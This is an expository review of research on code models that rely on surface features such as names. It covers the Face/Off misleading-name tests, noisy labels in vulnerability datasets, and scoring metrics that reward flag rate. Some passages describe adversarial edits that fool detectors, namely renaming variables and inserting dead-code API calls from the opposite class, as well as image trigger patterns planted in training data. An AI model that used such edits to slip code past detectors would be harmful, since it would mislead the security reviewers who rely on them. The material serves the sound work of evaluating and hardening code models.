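GPT-4 answered "not equivalent" for almost every pair in both languages. This helped its accuracy on the Java set, where most pairs differ, but badly hurt it on the C set, where most are equivalent. It gave that answer for pairs that really differed only 7 percentage points more often than for equivalent pairs on Java, and 3 points more often on C. GPT-4.1-nano had the same bias in the study by Saghatchian and colleagues, with a gap of 11 points.

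The same family of models fails in opposite ways on different tasks. GPT-4 missed or left out about half of the changes when it summarised programs. When it compared two versions side by side and could answer only "yes" or "no", it treated nearly any difference in the text as a difference in behaviour. A test with only one kind of edit would miss one of these failures.

Training helped. UniXCoder has only 110 million parameters, yet after training it did far better than GPT-4. Training also raised GPT-3.5's score from 59.4% to 82.3% on Java and from 30.1% to 88.8% on C. But the pairs came from only 19 Java and 18 C programs, and Shu and colleagues divided them randomly into training and test sets. The models were therefore tested on programs whose other mutants they had seen in training, and could have learned which kinds of edit tend to be harmless in those programs.

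The C test set contained 146 mutants of a type called ABSI, which inserts an absolute-value operation. The trained CodeT5+ classified all 146 correctly, but so did a simple decision tree whose inputs included the type of edit. CodeT5+ may therefore have recognized the type of edit without following the program's logic. A test on entirely new programs would be more convincing, as would a comparison with current models that can reason before they answer.

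The researchers also read 129 of the wrong answers. The largest group, 37 cases, involved operators such as `--` that change a variable while an expression uses it. In one, the mutation changed `(int)fdist` to `(int)--fdist`, which subtracts 1 before the conversion, but the model called the two versions equivalent. Another 33 involved comparisons that agree on some values but not others, such as `>=` and `==`. In 32 more, the answer depended on a fact established earlier in the function, such as a limit on a variable's value.

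## How can training data teach a model to rely on the wrong features?

In many of the failures described so far, the model treated an altered program as if it were the standard version. StarCoder wrote the usual branches under a reversed condition, and GPT-4 wrote that an altered heap function returned the smallest element, as such functions normally do. A common explanation is that these models learned from code in which surface patterns nearly always matched behaviour, so training rarely required them to work out the behaviour itself.

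### Why code is so predictable

Names, formatting and the order of methods usually have no effect on what a program does. Yet *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (Allamanis, Barr and colleagues, 2017) reports that identifiers make up almost 70% of the characters in code. These characters are far from random, because programmers also write for other people and prefer conventional, familiar code that is easier to understand and maintain.

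Hindle and colleagues, in *On the Naturalness of Software*, proposed that the programs people actually write are mostly simple and repetitive, so a statistical model can predict them. This idea is now known as the naturalness hypothesis. They tested it with n-gram models, which estimate the next token by counting what followed the same few tokens in the training data. After `for (i = 0; i < 10`, for example, almost every program continues with `; i++)`. They measured predictability by cross-entropy:

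H = −(1/n) × Σ log₂ p(token i | the tokens before it)

A cross-entropy of 3 bits means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2³ = 8 equally likely tokens. For English, cross-entropy fell from about 10 bits without context to just under 8 with context. For Java projects, it fell below 2 bits in some cases.

Java's simple grammar could explain part of this difference, so Hindle and colleagues also trained a model on each of ten Java projects and tested it on the other nine. Every project was easier to predict from its own code than from another project's. Code was also easier to predict from the same application area (about 3 to 4.5 bits) than from other areas (5 to 5.5 bits). Projects evidently have their own coding patterns beyond those the language requires.

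Code is probably less unusual than the comparison with general English suggests. *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018) found that technical and legal English are repetitive in much the same way. This doesn't weaken the explanation of the models' failures, which requires only that surface patterns predict the answer, and code has plenty of those patterns.

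### Useful clues and spurious correlations

Many of these patterns are useful. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015) examined 8,296 bug fixes from ten projects and found that language models assigned lower probability to buggy code than to ordinary code, and that the fixes raised the probability. It therefore makes sense for a programmer hunting for a bug to check the improbable lines first, though this can flag unusual code that is correct and miss common code that is wrong.

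It is harder to say when a clue is spurious. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that isn't causal. Few machine-learning researchers use the term that way, as Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found when they reviewed 287 papers:

| What makes a correlation spurious | Papers |
|---|---|
| It doesn't hold on new data | 126 |
| It isn't relevant to the task | 104 |
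| Using it causes social or ethical harm | 80 |
| A person wouldn't use it for the task | 53 |
| It isn't causal | 12 |

Some papers belong in more than one row. The choice of definition matters for code. Suppose a model predicts that a function returns a sum because one of its variables is called `total`. The correlation isn't causal, because the programmer's intention led to both the name and the code. It is also irrelevant to output prediction. But it holds in most new programs, and people use it too.

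For edited programs, the most useful definition of a spurious correlation is a statistical link in the training data between a feature and the answer that fails when someone varies the feature independently of the program's behaviour. The link between the variable name `total` and the returned value is spurious because renaming the variable breaks it. But variable names are legitimate evidence for a model whose task is to suggest a name for the function.

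A shortcut is a decision rule, learned by a model, that relies on a spurious correlation in the data. A dataset can contain a spurious correlation that a particular model never uses. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) also distinguishes shortcuts from spurious correlations, and adds that even a perfect correlation can be spurious.

The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world from those that arise from how people collected the data. Accurate names belong to the first group, because programmers everywhere try to choose them. If most of a dataset's vulnerable functions came from one project, that project's house style would predict vulnerability, but only because of the sampling. Datasets for training vulnerability detectors contain many such artefacts. More data from the same source won't remove either type.

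### One shortcut can cause both kinds of failure

We can represent a program as a pair (b, s), where b is the features that determine its behaviour and s is the surface features, such as names, that accompany that behaviour without affecting it. The correct answer depends only on b, so we can write it as f(b). *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri, 2022) splits images in the same way.

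Now suppose that a model has learned a rule g that uses only s. On most training programs, g(s) equals f(b), because the surface and the behaviour go together. Edits separate them:

- A meaning-preserving edit turns (b, s) into (b, s′). The correct answer is still f(b), but the model's answer moves from g(s) to g(s′).
- A meaning-changing edit turns (b, s) into (b′, s). The correct answer becomes f(b′), but the model's answer is still g(s).

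The model reacts when it shouldn't and fails to react when it should, and one rule explains both mistakes.

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an image classifier that they could run backwards, from its internal values to an image. They took the values that determine the predicted category from one picture, combined them with all the other values from a second picture, and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second picture, but the network assigned it the same probabilities as the first across all 1,000 categories.

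The table sets out what to expect from different models, assuming that the changing edit also changes the correct answer.

| What the model uses | Preserving edit that alters the surface | Changing edit that leaves the surface alone |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Answer stays right | Answer changes as it should |
| Surface | Answer may change, wrongly | Answer stays the same, wrongly |
| Both | Answer changes if the new surface outweighs the behaviour | Answer stays the same if the surface outweighs the new behaviour |
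| Neither, always the same answer | Answer stays the same | Answer stays the same, wrongly |
| Neither, random answers | Answer changes at random | Answer changes at random |

In real programs, a surface feature can also affect behaviour. The operator in `n > best` helps determine what the program does, but a model can associate that token with familiar continuations without following the logic. A model that relies on surface features may therefore react a little when the operator changes.

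A model that guesses at random will also make both kinds of mistake, so finding both doesn't prove that the model has learned a shortcut. The direction of the errors is more informative. If the model relies on names, its wrong answers after a renaming should tend to fit the new names, while random errors should not.

### An example with 1,000 functions

Suppose a model has to decide whether a function returns the largest or the smallest number in a list. Its training set has 1,000 functions, half of each kind. In 980 of them the function's name is accurate. In the other 20, someone changed the comparison and forgot to change the name, as here:

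```python
def get_largest(nums):
    best = nums[0]
    for n in nums:
        if n < best:
            best = n
    return best
```

The first of three models uses only the name. The second uses only the loop, but it is still learning to read loops and gets 90% of them right. The third uses both the name and the loop.

The combining model has to choose between the name and its own reading of the loop when the two disagree. The name is right 98% of the time, or odds of 49 to 1, and the model's reading is right 90% of the time, or 9 to 1. If the two kinds of error are independent, the odds favour the name by 49/9, or about 5.4 to 1. The model therefore follows the name whenever there is one, which is the more accurate choice on data like the training set.

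The table shows how many of 1,000 similar functions each model gets right on average.

| Test | Name only | Loop only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary functions | 980 | 900 | 980 |
| Names replaced by placeholders such as `func0` | 500 | 900 | 900 |
| `get_largest` and `get_smallest` exchanged | 20 | 900 | 20 |
| Comparison reversed, names kept | 20 | 900 | 20 |

The only model that always reads the code would rank last on an ordinary benchmark. The combining model can read most of the loops, but this hardly shows in its scores until the names are removed. It loses 80 correct answers when the names are removed and 960 when they are misleading. It would trust its reading of a loop over a misleading name only if it read loops with more than 98% accuracy.

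### Why training favours the shortcut

Training usually minimises the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. In the example, a model that guesses has an average loss of ln 2, or 0.693. A model that gives 98% probability to the answer suggested by the name has a loss of:

−0.98 × ln 0.98 − 0.02 × ln 0.02 = 0.098

The name rule removes 86% of the loss before the model has learned anything about loops. It also weakens the pressure to learn about them. Take a simple model that adds a score for the name to a score for the loop, and suppose that the loop score always points to the right answer. Each training example then pushes the loop's weight up in proportion to the probability that the model still gives to the wrong answer. At the start this is 0.5 per function, or 500 in total. Once the model has learned the name rule, the total is:

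980 × 0.02 + 20 × 0.98 = 39.2

Less than 8% of the original push remains, and half of that comes from the 20 exceptions. With enough training, this simple model would still learn to rely on the loop. A large network can instead memorise the 20 exceptions.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists such memorisation as one reason models learn shortcuts. Another is that training data normally give the right answer without showing how to reach it. Models also tend to learn simple features before complicated ones, and they favour a spurious feature when it is less noisy than the relevant one. In the example, the name is easier to read than the loop, and it is also less noisy because names mislead less often than the model misreads loops.

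Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the loss function, which does not train a model to use every relevant feature once some of them predict the answer well enough. They trained a network to tell points on a small sphere from points on a larger one. The network reached 100% accuracy, yet they could move a point from one sphere to the other without changing the prediction.

Much of the evidence on how models learn shortcuts comes from images. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri added a fixed pattern to a few training images of one class. With some patterns, the network learned to link the pattern to the class from just one to three altered images among 50,000 or more. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed, so a standard test would not have revealed the problem.

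*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) provides some evidence from text as well. It found that language models rely on links between sentence structure and subject area. The paper describes its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 as speculative because their training data could not be confirmed. It did not test reasoning models.

Two results in the earlier sections compare code models' behavior directly with their training data. Yefet and colleagues fooled code2vec with names they found by counting names in its training data, and StarCoder's performance dropped more when an edit introduced the rarer of two operators. Both results fit the argument that models learn to rely on spurious correlations, but showing that a correlation caused a failure requires stronger tests, such as training the same model with and without that correlation in its data.

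### Face/Off: removing names and replacing them with misleading ones

The most detailed test of reliance on names is Face/Off, which Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) introduced in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*. They compared four versions of each program:

- The original names.
- Similar names, chosen with CodeBERT.
- Placeholders such as `func0` and `var0`.
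- Misleading names, taken from an unrelated program and assigned by type and order of appearance.

They renamed only identifiers defined inside the code shown to the model, and confirmed that the syntax trees were otherwise identical.

In the most informative test, the model saw a program and had to choose between the correct description and a description of the program that had supplied the misleading names. In another test, it had to complete a partly written HumanEval function.

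| Model and task | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choosing a description** | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |
| **Completing a function** | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.9% | 65.4% | 55.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.2% | 58.3% | 40.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2% | 89.4% | 57.5% |
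| GPT-4o-mini | 88.2% | 83.9% | 73.2% |

Placeholder names barely affected which description three of the four models chose, but misleading names lowered their scores by 20 to 25 points. The combining model in the example shows the same pattern. These models had enough other evidence to choose correctly, but the misleading names sometimes outweighed it.

The errors were also the ones a shortcut predicts, since the only wrong option was the description that fitted the misleading names. But a model that used only those names would have chosen that description nearly every time and scored close to 0%. GPT-3.5's 52.4% could equally come from guessing or from following the names about half the time. The other three models chose correctly about three quarters of the time.

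The models may not have chosen correctly by reading the program's logic, because the programs still contained the original names of external functions and variables, which often reveal what a program is for. Shen and colleagues moved these names away from the places where the code used them, without changing the programs' behaviour. In a related task, where the model had to say whether a single description matched the code, this lowered accuracy by a further 2 to 4 points compared with placeholder programs with a similar amount of dead code. The external names still appeared once in each program, so their full contribution may be larger.

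### What the other tasks measure

Misleading names reduced performance the most in all the main tasks. For code search, Shen and colleagues used a score that is 100 if the right program always comes first in the results. CodeBERT's score fell from 93 to 73 with placeholders and to 37 with misleading names. GraphCodeBERT, which also uses data flow, did slightly better. Its score fell from 94 to 80 with placeholders and to 46 with misleading names.

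The summary scores are harder to interpret because they measure word overlap with a human-written description. GPT-3.5 scored 18.75 on the original programs and 14.97 when placeholders replaced the names. When Shen and colleagues kept the original names but shuffled all the tokens, it still scored 15.04. A shuffled program has no logic to follow, so much of this score must come from recognising the topic. When the names were misleading, the summaries moved towards the meaning of those names but stayed closer to the original meaning.

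Code completion has a different problem. In one example, the original function computes the mean absolute deviation of a list, which is the average distance from the mean. With misleading names, GPT-3.5 saw this beginning:

```python
def even_odd_count(num):
    even_count = sum(num) / len(num)
```

The model continued by counting the even and odd numbers and returning the difference. This contradicts the second line, which computes an average, so the names influenced the model. But the test left out the English description of the task, and many functions could begin by computing an average. A human programmer might also have trusted the function's name.

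GPT-3.5 completed the same function correctly with placeholders. The line about the average wouldn't have been enough to identify the task, so the model must have had another source of information. It may have seen HumanEval in training, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for their results in general. Familiarity with the benchmark could also help explain how DeepSeek-Coder-V2 completed 89% of the functions without a description or a meaningful name.

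### When the code makes the answer obvious

Shen and colleagues added a control in which names should matter less. They asked three models to identify a variable's type, such as a number or a list, in cases where nearby code determines the type. For each of 317 variables, they kept the original name, replaced it with a placeholder, or used a name that normally goes with another type.

| Variable's name | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
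|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5% | 82.6% | 90.2% |
| Placeholder | 88.3% | 79.5% | 90.2% |
| Misleading | 89.0% | 84.9% | 87.4% |

None of the differences from the original names was statistically significant. The example with 1,000 functions suggests one explanation: if a model can read the relevant code reliably, it relies on that code more than on the name. But this control changed only one name in each program, whereas the main tests changed every eligible name, including the function's. In a separate test of single renamings, changing the function's name hurt summaries the most, even though it appeared less often than parameters or local variables. The effect in the type test may therefore be smaller partly because the edit was smaller.

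### Attempts to reduce the dependence on names

The researchers tried warning the larger models that names might be unreliable. Some prompts included renamed examples with correct answers, and others told the model to replace the names with placeholders before summarising the code. These prompts improved several scores on code with misleading names, but none brought them back to the level reached with the original names.

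That target is too demanding, because once the original names are gone, a model that ignores the misleading ones can only be expected to do as well as it does with placeholders. Even with the best prompts, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 did worse than that.

For smaller models, Shen and colleagues changed the training data instead. The results for CodeT5 show the trade-off, again using word overlap with human-written descriptions:

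| Training data | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original programs | 22.64 | 16.75 | 11.69 |
| Programs with placeholders | 20.85 | 19.24 | 14.95 |
| Half of each | 22.68 | 19.28 | 12.34 |

CodeBERT and a small DeepSeek model responded similarly. The mixed data helped CodeT5 with placeholders without hurting its performance on the original programs, but it helped little with misleading names. This makes sense because placeholders remove a clue without contradicting it. Meaningful names in the mixed data were still as reliable as before, so nothing in the training pushed the model to rely on them less.

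### Newer models, and people

The Face/Off paper appeared in September 2026, but its large language models date from 2024, and several of the smaller models are older. Its results therefore don't show how much names mislead current models, particularly those that reason at length before answering. In the experiment by Spiess and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro lost less than one point on output prediction when common but unrelated names replaced the originals.

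Other recent work suggests that the problem persists. *When Names Disappear* (2025) found that removing names lowered models' accuracy at predicting a program's execution, a task that shouldn't require them. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 kept plausible but wrong names when rewriting deliberately obscured code in readable form. Such names can mislead the next reader, though keeping them doesn't prove that the model misunderstood the code.

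Familiar patterns other than names can also override the evidence. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) gave models formal rules for a C-like language and tested whether they could predict how programs would end. In 695 of its 822 failures, one DeepSeek-Qwen model with 32 billion parameters predicted that an invalid program would run successfully. The paper concludes that the models rely on what they learned in training instead of applying the supplied rules. But a general tendency to predict success would produce the same errors.

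People rely on names too. Shen and colleagues cite research showing that descriptive names help programmers find some defects faster, and that misleading landmarks in code can give them a false first impression. They did not test people on the Face/Off programs, so their results can't show whether programmers would have made fewer mistakes than the models. Unlike the models in these tests, programmers can run the code or read its documentation.

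## What do vulnerability detectors learn from their datasets?

A vulnerability detector learns from functions labelled vulnerable or safe. Checking hundreds of thousands of functions by hand would take too long, so most large datasets take their labels from the history of open-source projects. Labelling functions this way creates patterns that predict the label but have little to do with security.

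### From security fixes to labels

When developers fix a flaw, they save the changes as a commit. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023) describes how two common datasets use these commits. BigVul's 188,636 C and C++ functions come from fixes linked in a public vulnerability database. If a fix changed a function, BigVul labels the version from before the fix vulnerable. It labels the other functions in the same files non-vulnerable. Devign's creators searched commit messages for security-related keywords, then checked by hand which commits fixed vulnerabilities.

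Both methods assume that every function changed by a security fix was vulnerable. Suppose a developer fixes a buffer overflow by giving a function an extra parameter for the buffer's size. Every caller must now pass the size, so the commit changes the callers too, and the dataset labels them all vulnerable.

Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, examined 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three datasets. Only 39 of those from BigVul, 47 from Devign and 65 from the newer DiverseVul were actually vulnerable. Knock-on changes, such as updates to the callers of a fixed function, caused between 38% and 66% of the wrong labels, depending on the dataset. In Devign, more than half of the wrong labels came from commits misidentified as security fixes.

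Other estimates of the share of Devign labels that are correct range from 80%, by Croft and colleagues, to 24%, in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024). The estimates differ partly because Croft and colleagues could accept a function as vulnerable if it called a vulnerable one, while the other two studies required the flaw to be in the function itself.

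Duplicates cause a different problem, because a detector could recognise functions from memory if they appear in both the training and test sets. Ding and colleagues found that 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in BigVul's test set also appeared in its training set. In another dataset, CVEFixes, the figure was 18.9%. When Croft and colleagues removed duplicates from the datasets they studied, detection scores fell by up to 82%.

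Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul to avoid these problems. It labels a function vulnerable only if the fix changed no other function or if the official description of the flaw supports the label. It also removes copies, and its test functions are newer than its training functions. In manual checks, 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% of those from the second were correct.

StarCoder2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, had an F1-score of 68.26% for vulnerable functions on BigVul and 3.09% on PrimeVul. PrimeVul has better labels, but they don't explain the whole difference, because F1 also falls when vulnerable functions are rarer, and they make up about 3% of PrimeVul and 5% or 6% of BigVul. Other fine-tuned models of this size in the same paper reached 18% to 21% on PrimeVul, which is still poor.

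### Can anyone judge a function by itself?

Even a correct label may be impossible to work out from the function alone. One function in DiverseVul contains this line:

```c
const int slice_size = input_size / num_splits;
```

If `num_splits` is zero, the program crashes. But you can't tell from the function alone whether any caller can pass zero, because the callers might all check the value first.

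Risse and colleagues found that all 151 truly vulnerable functions in their sample could be judged vulnerable only with information from outside the function, usually about its arguments or the other functions it called. For 82 of 90 functions labelled safe, they could also imagine surrounding code that would make the function vulnerable.

A detector can do better than guessing on single functions without being certain that a function is vulnerable. For example, a function that divides by an unchecked argument is riskier than one that checks it first, and a model can learn this without relying on a spurious correlation. Missing context lowers the best achievable score, but not necessarily to chance. The conclusion that there is no evidence that detectors can identify vulnerabilities in single functions therefore goes too far.

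### How far can word counts go?

Risse and colleagues trained a classifier only on how many times each word appears in a function, to find out how much of the published performance is possible without following a program's logic. The classifier combines many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Training and testing it took 30 minutes on a laptop.

The last column below gives the score of a detector that classifies every function as vulnerable. It is calculated from the share of functions labelled vulnerable.

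| Dataset | Word counts, F1 | Best published detector, F1 | Flag everything, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 86% | 96% | 9% |
| Devign | 62% | 68% | 65% |
| DiverseVul | 11% | 48% | 10% |

An F1-score of 86% on BigVul means that the classifier found at least 75% of the functions labelled vulnerable, even if it raised no false alarms. If exact copies make up only about 13% of the vulnerable test functions, they can't explain most of these detections, so something else in the vocabulary must separate the two classes.

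The F1-score on Devign is much less impressive, since flagging everything as vulnerable scores slightly higher. Accuracy is more informative for this dataset because the two classes are nearly equal in size. Word counts gave 63.2% accuracy, compared with 67.6% for the best published detector and about 52% for always giving the more common answer. Word counts therefore achieve most of the best detector's improvement over that baseline, although even the best detector isn't very accurate.

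This experiment shows that a model can score well on BigVul and Devign without using the order or structure of the code. It doesn't show that the published detectors work this way, because two models can get similar scores from different features. On DiverseVul, the best detector must use something beyond what this classifier found in the word counts. Risse and colleagues acknowledge they haven't proved which features the detectors use, although they later call spurious correlations the only plausible explanation for the high scores.

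Some word counts also carry legitimate information. A function that never calls `malloc` or a similar routine can't allocate memory that way and then fail to free it. To learn what a particular detector relies on, researchers have to change a feature and see whether the detector's output changes.

### Training on one edit and testing on another

*Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (Risse and Böhme, 2023) tested six detectors built on small pre-trained models, including CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder. It used 11 edits that leave the vulnerability label unchanged, such as renaming the function, adding comments and reordering parameters.

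Earlier researchers had found that training on edited programs restores most of the accuracy lost to the same edits. Risse and Böhme asked whether the detectors had learned to ignore irrelevant changes in general or had merely got used to one kind. Let S(A, B) be a detector's score when it trains on A and is tested on B. Tr and Te are the ordinary training and test sets, and Trₖ and Teₖ are the same sets after edit k. Their first algorithm computes three averages:

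1. S(Tr, Teₖ) − S(Tr, Te), the effect of editing only the test functions.
2. S(Trₖ, Teₖ) − S(Tr, Te), the effect of editing both sets in the same way.
3. S(Trₖ, Teⱼ) − S(Tr, Te), with j different from k, the effect of editing them in different ways.

They ran it on Devign and on VulDeePecker, a dataset of C and C++ code samples. The table gives the average change across the six detectors, in percentage points.

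| Training functions | Test functions | Devign, accuracy | VulDeePecker, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | Edited | −2.5 | −4.3 |
| Edited | Edited in the same way | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| Edited | Edited in a different way | −3.2 | −5.9 |

Training on the same edit recovered most of the loss. Training on a different edit made the scores fall further, on average, than with no edited training data. These extra losses were 0.7 and 1.6 points, which the paper reports as 30.2% and 77.5%. Those percentages are averages over the detectors, and they are large partly because some detectors had lost very little to begin with.

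The extra loss is also hard to interpret, because the algorithm never trains a detector on edited functions and then tests it on unedited ones. These detectors saw only edited code in training, so each might do slightly worse on any code without its edit. The finding that the benefit doesn't transfer is better supported. In another test, however, detectors trained on a random mixture of edits recovered part of the loss on an edit left out of the mixture, perhaps because several of the edits are similar.

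The average losses also combine edits with very different effects. Renaming usually lowered accuracy by about one point or less. Adding code from the training set as a comment lowered it by 2.1 to 11.5 points, depending on the detector, and adding a call to an extra function lowered it by 1.8 to 18.1. A comment can't make a function vulnerable, so the detectors must have been using words that have no effect on the program.

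### Testing on the repaired function

Risse and Böhme's second algorithm instead tests whether a detector changes its prediction when a repair changes a function's meaning and should change its label. Devign contains functions from before a security fix but not the repaired versions, so a detector trained on it never has to distinguish the two. Risse and Böhme retrieved the repaired versions from the projects' histories and built VulnPatchPairs, a dataset of about 13,100 pairs.

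| Training data | Accuracy on ordinary Devign | Accuracy on the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Devign | 65.7% | 43.4% |
| Pairs | 55.9% | 59.8% |

The detectors trained on ordinary Devign did worse than random guessing on the pairs. Risse and Böhme conclude that these detectors can't distinguish vulnerable functions from repaired ones, but a detector that ignored the repair would give both versions the same answer and score exactly 50%. CodeBERT scored 29.4%, so it must have reacted to some difference between the versions, often labelling the vulnerable one safe and the repaired one vulnerable.

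CodeBERT flagged 59% of the vulnerable functions, and its 29.4% accuracy implies that it flagged nearly all of the repaired ones. The paper separately reports 85% for the repaired functions, possibly because the scores come from different stages of training, but either figure is well above 59%. Repairs often add code, so the detector may have associated longer functions with vulnerability. The researchers also extracted the repaired functions separately from the original dataset, which could have introduced formatting differences. Neither explanation has been tested here, but either would make the result evidence of a shortcut, not just of insensitivity.

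### Names from the opposite class

Rahman, Ceka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection* that detectors do rely on names, despite the small effect of renaming in the experiments above. They counted variable names in the training data and found some that were common in vulnerable functions but absent from safe ones, and vice versa. They then gave each test function names from the opposite class.

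They did the same with calls to library functions (API calls), inserting calls typical of the opposite class as dead code. The table shows F1-scores, with random names and random dead code for comparison.

| Change to the test functions | CodeBERT, Devign | CodeBERT, BigVul | UniXcoder, Devign | UniXcoder, BigVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Random names | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
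| Five commonest names from the opposite class | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Random dead code | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Dead code with calls from the opposite class | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.11 |

Random names had little effect on Devign because they don't consistently point to either answer. Names from the opposite class point to the wrong answer, and they lowered every score. Misleading names had a similar effect in the Face/Off experiments, and placeholders had a much smaller one.

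In one example, a function allocates memory and fails to release it properly. CodeBERT gave a 95% probability that it was vulnerable. After Rahman and colleagues renamed `s`, `nbits` and `inverse` to `out1`, `dst0` and `out0`, the probability fell to 23%, although the memory leak was still there.

### Trying to average the names away

Rahman and colleagues then tried to stop detectors from using these features, with a method called CausalVul. It draws on causal inference, a branch of statistics that separates the effect of one factor from the influence of others that vary with it. For example, if inexperienced programmers often use the name `myvar` and also write more vulnerabilities, the name will predict vulnerability without causing it. The method uses this formula:

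P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ over M of P(Y | x, M) × P(M)

Y is the label, x is the function and M is the set of surface features, such as names. The "do" means that the researcher sets the code to x, which breaks the usual link between the code and the programmer's habits. The right-hand side averages the prediction over many possible values of M, so the names that happen to appear in this function should no longer determine the prediction.

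CausalVul's detector combines two lists of numbers. The first comes from the full model and represents the function being classified. The second comes from the model's first four layers, which tend to record simpler features, and represents a different function. During training, this other function has the same label as the first and similar names, which encourages the detector to take information about names from the second list. To classify a new function, CausalVul pairs the first list with lists from 40 randomly chosen training functions and averages the 40 predictions.

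The weakness is that the first list still contains information about the names. The method works only to the extent that training has made the detector get that information from the second list.

The results fit this concern. On Devign functions with misleading API calls, the best version of CausalVul raised UniXcoder's F1-score from 0.35 to 0.57, not far from the ordinary model's 0.64 on unedited functions. On BigVul, it raised the score only from 0.09 to 0.14, while the ordinary model scored 0.39 on unedited functions. The paper's largest claimed improvement on BigVul, 100%, is a rise from 0.05 to 0.10. CausalVul also raised scores on unedited functions, usually by a few points.

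The edits in these tests changed the same features that CausalVul was designed to neutralise. As Risse and Böhme point out, the experiments don't show how CausalVul handles other kinds of edit.

### What can a detector score by guessing?

PrimeVul includes pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. Ding and colleagues give a model credit for a pair only if it flags the vulnerable version and clears the repaired one. Researchers still use this test. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), for instance, uses 187 of the pairs on the grounds that a model that really reasons about the code should get both versions right.

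A detector tested on the vulnerable and fixed versions of a function can label both correctly, flag both as vulnerable, clear both, or reverse the labels. Most of these tests show the model one version at a time. A variant in *TREAT* (2025) shows both together, which is a different task because the model can compare them directly.

Consider a model that knows nothing about security and flags each function independently with probability q. The chance that it flags the vulnerable version is q, and the chance that it clears the repaired one is 1 − q. The probability of getting the pair right is therefore:

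q(1 − q) = 1/4 − (q − 1/2)²

This probability is highest, at 25%, when q is 1/2. The probability of a reversed answer is the same, because that also requires the model to clear one version and flag the other.

The F1-score, by contrast, keeps rising as the model flags more functions. Half of the functions are vulnerable, so on average half of the model's flags are right. The model finds a share q of the vulnerable functions, which makes its F1-score about 2q/(1 + 2q).

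| Probability of flagging | Pair correct | Pair reversed | Both flagged | Both cleared | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 9% | 1% | 81% | 17% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 90% | 9% | 9% | 81% | 1% | 64% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 67% |

A model can thus raise its F1-score from 17% to 67% without learning anything, just by flagging more functions. Subtracting reversed pairs from correct ones removes this effect, because the difference is zero for every value of q.

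### The flag rate in current models

In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) tested seven models through their developers' or hosts' interfaces on six sets of function pairs, and 61 smaller open models on the largest set. Each model judged each function three times, and the majority verdict counted.

Across the 42 combinations of the seven models and six sets, F1-scores correlated strongly with the share of pairs in which the model flagged both versions (rank correlation 0.86). The correlation between F1 and the share of correct pairs was only 0.16, which is hard to distinguish from zero.

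The table shows results for five of the models on 1,000 pairs. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows how often both verdicts were correct when a model gave the two members of a pair different verdicts.

| Model | Correct | Reversed | Both flagged | Both cleared | F1 | Right when verdicts differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 1.9% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 62.8% | 90% |
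| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 1.9% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 67.2% | 85% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 3.7% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 66.7% | 87% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 3.4% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 52.4% | 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 11.2% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 59.0% | 65% |

GPT-5.2 has the highest F1-score, but it is barely above the 66.7% that a model would get by flagging everything. Qwen3-8B, a model small enough to run on a good home computer, gets more pairs right than Claude Opus 4.8, but it also reverses six times as many.

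The results in the last column are more favourable to the large models than the paper's conclusion. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the text shared by the two versions determines the verdict, and this is true for most pairs. Claude Opus 4.8 rarely changed its verdict when the code was repaired, but when it did, it was right nine times out of ten.

This also shows why 25% is a misleading standard for real models. The guessing model reaches it only because it guesses independently on two nearly identical functions. A real model tends to give both functions the same answer, and 64 of the 68 models did so significantly more often than independent guessing would predict. A model with few correct pairs can therefore have learned something if it has even fewer reversed pairs. For 37 of the 61 open models, the difference between the numbers of correct and reversed pairs was not statistically distinguishable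 from zero. The seven models that aren't open all did better.

### Is the missing information in the function?

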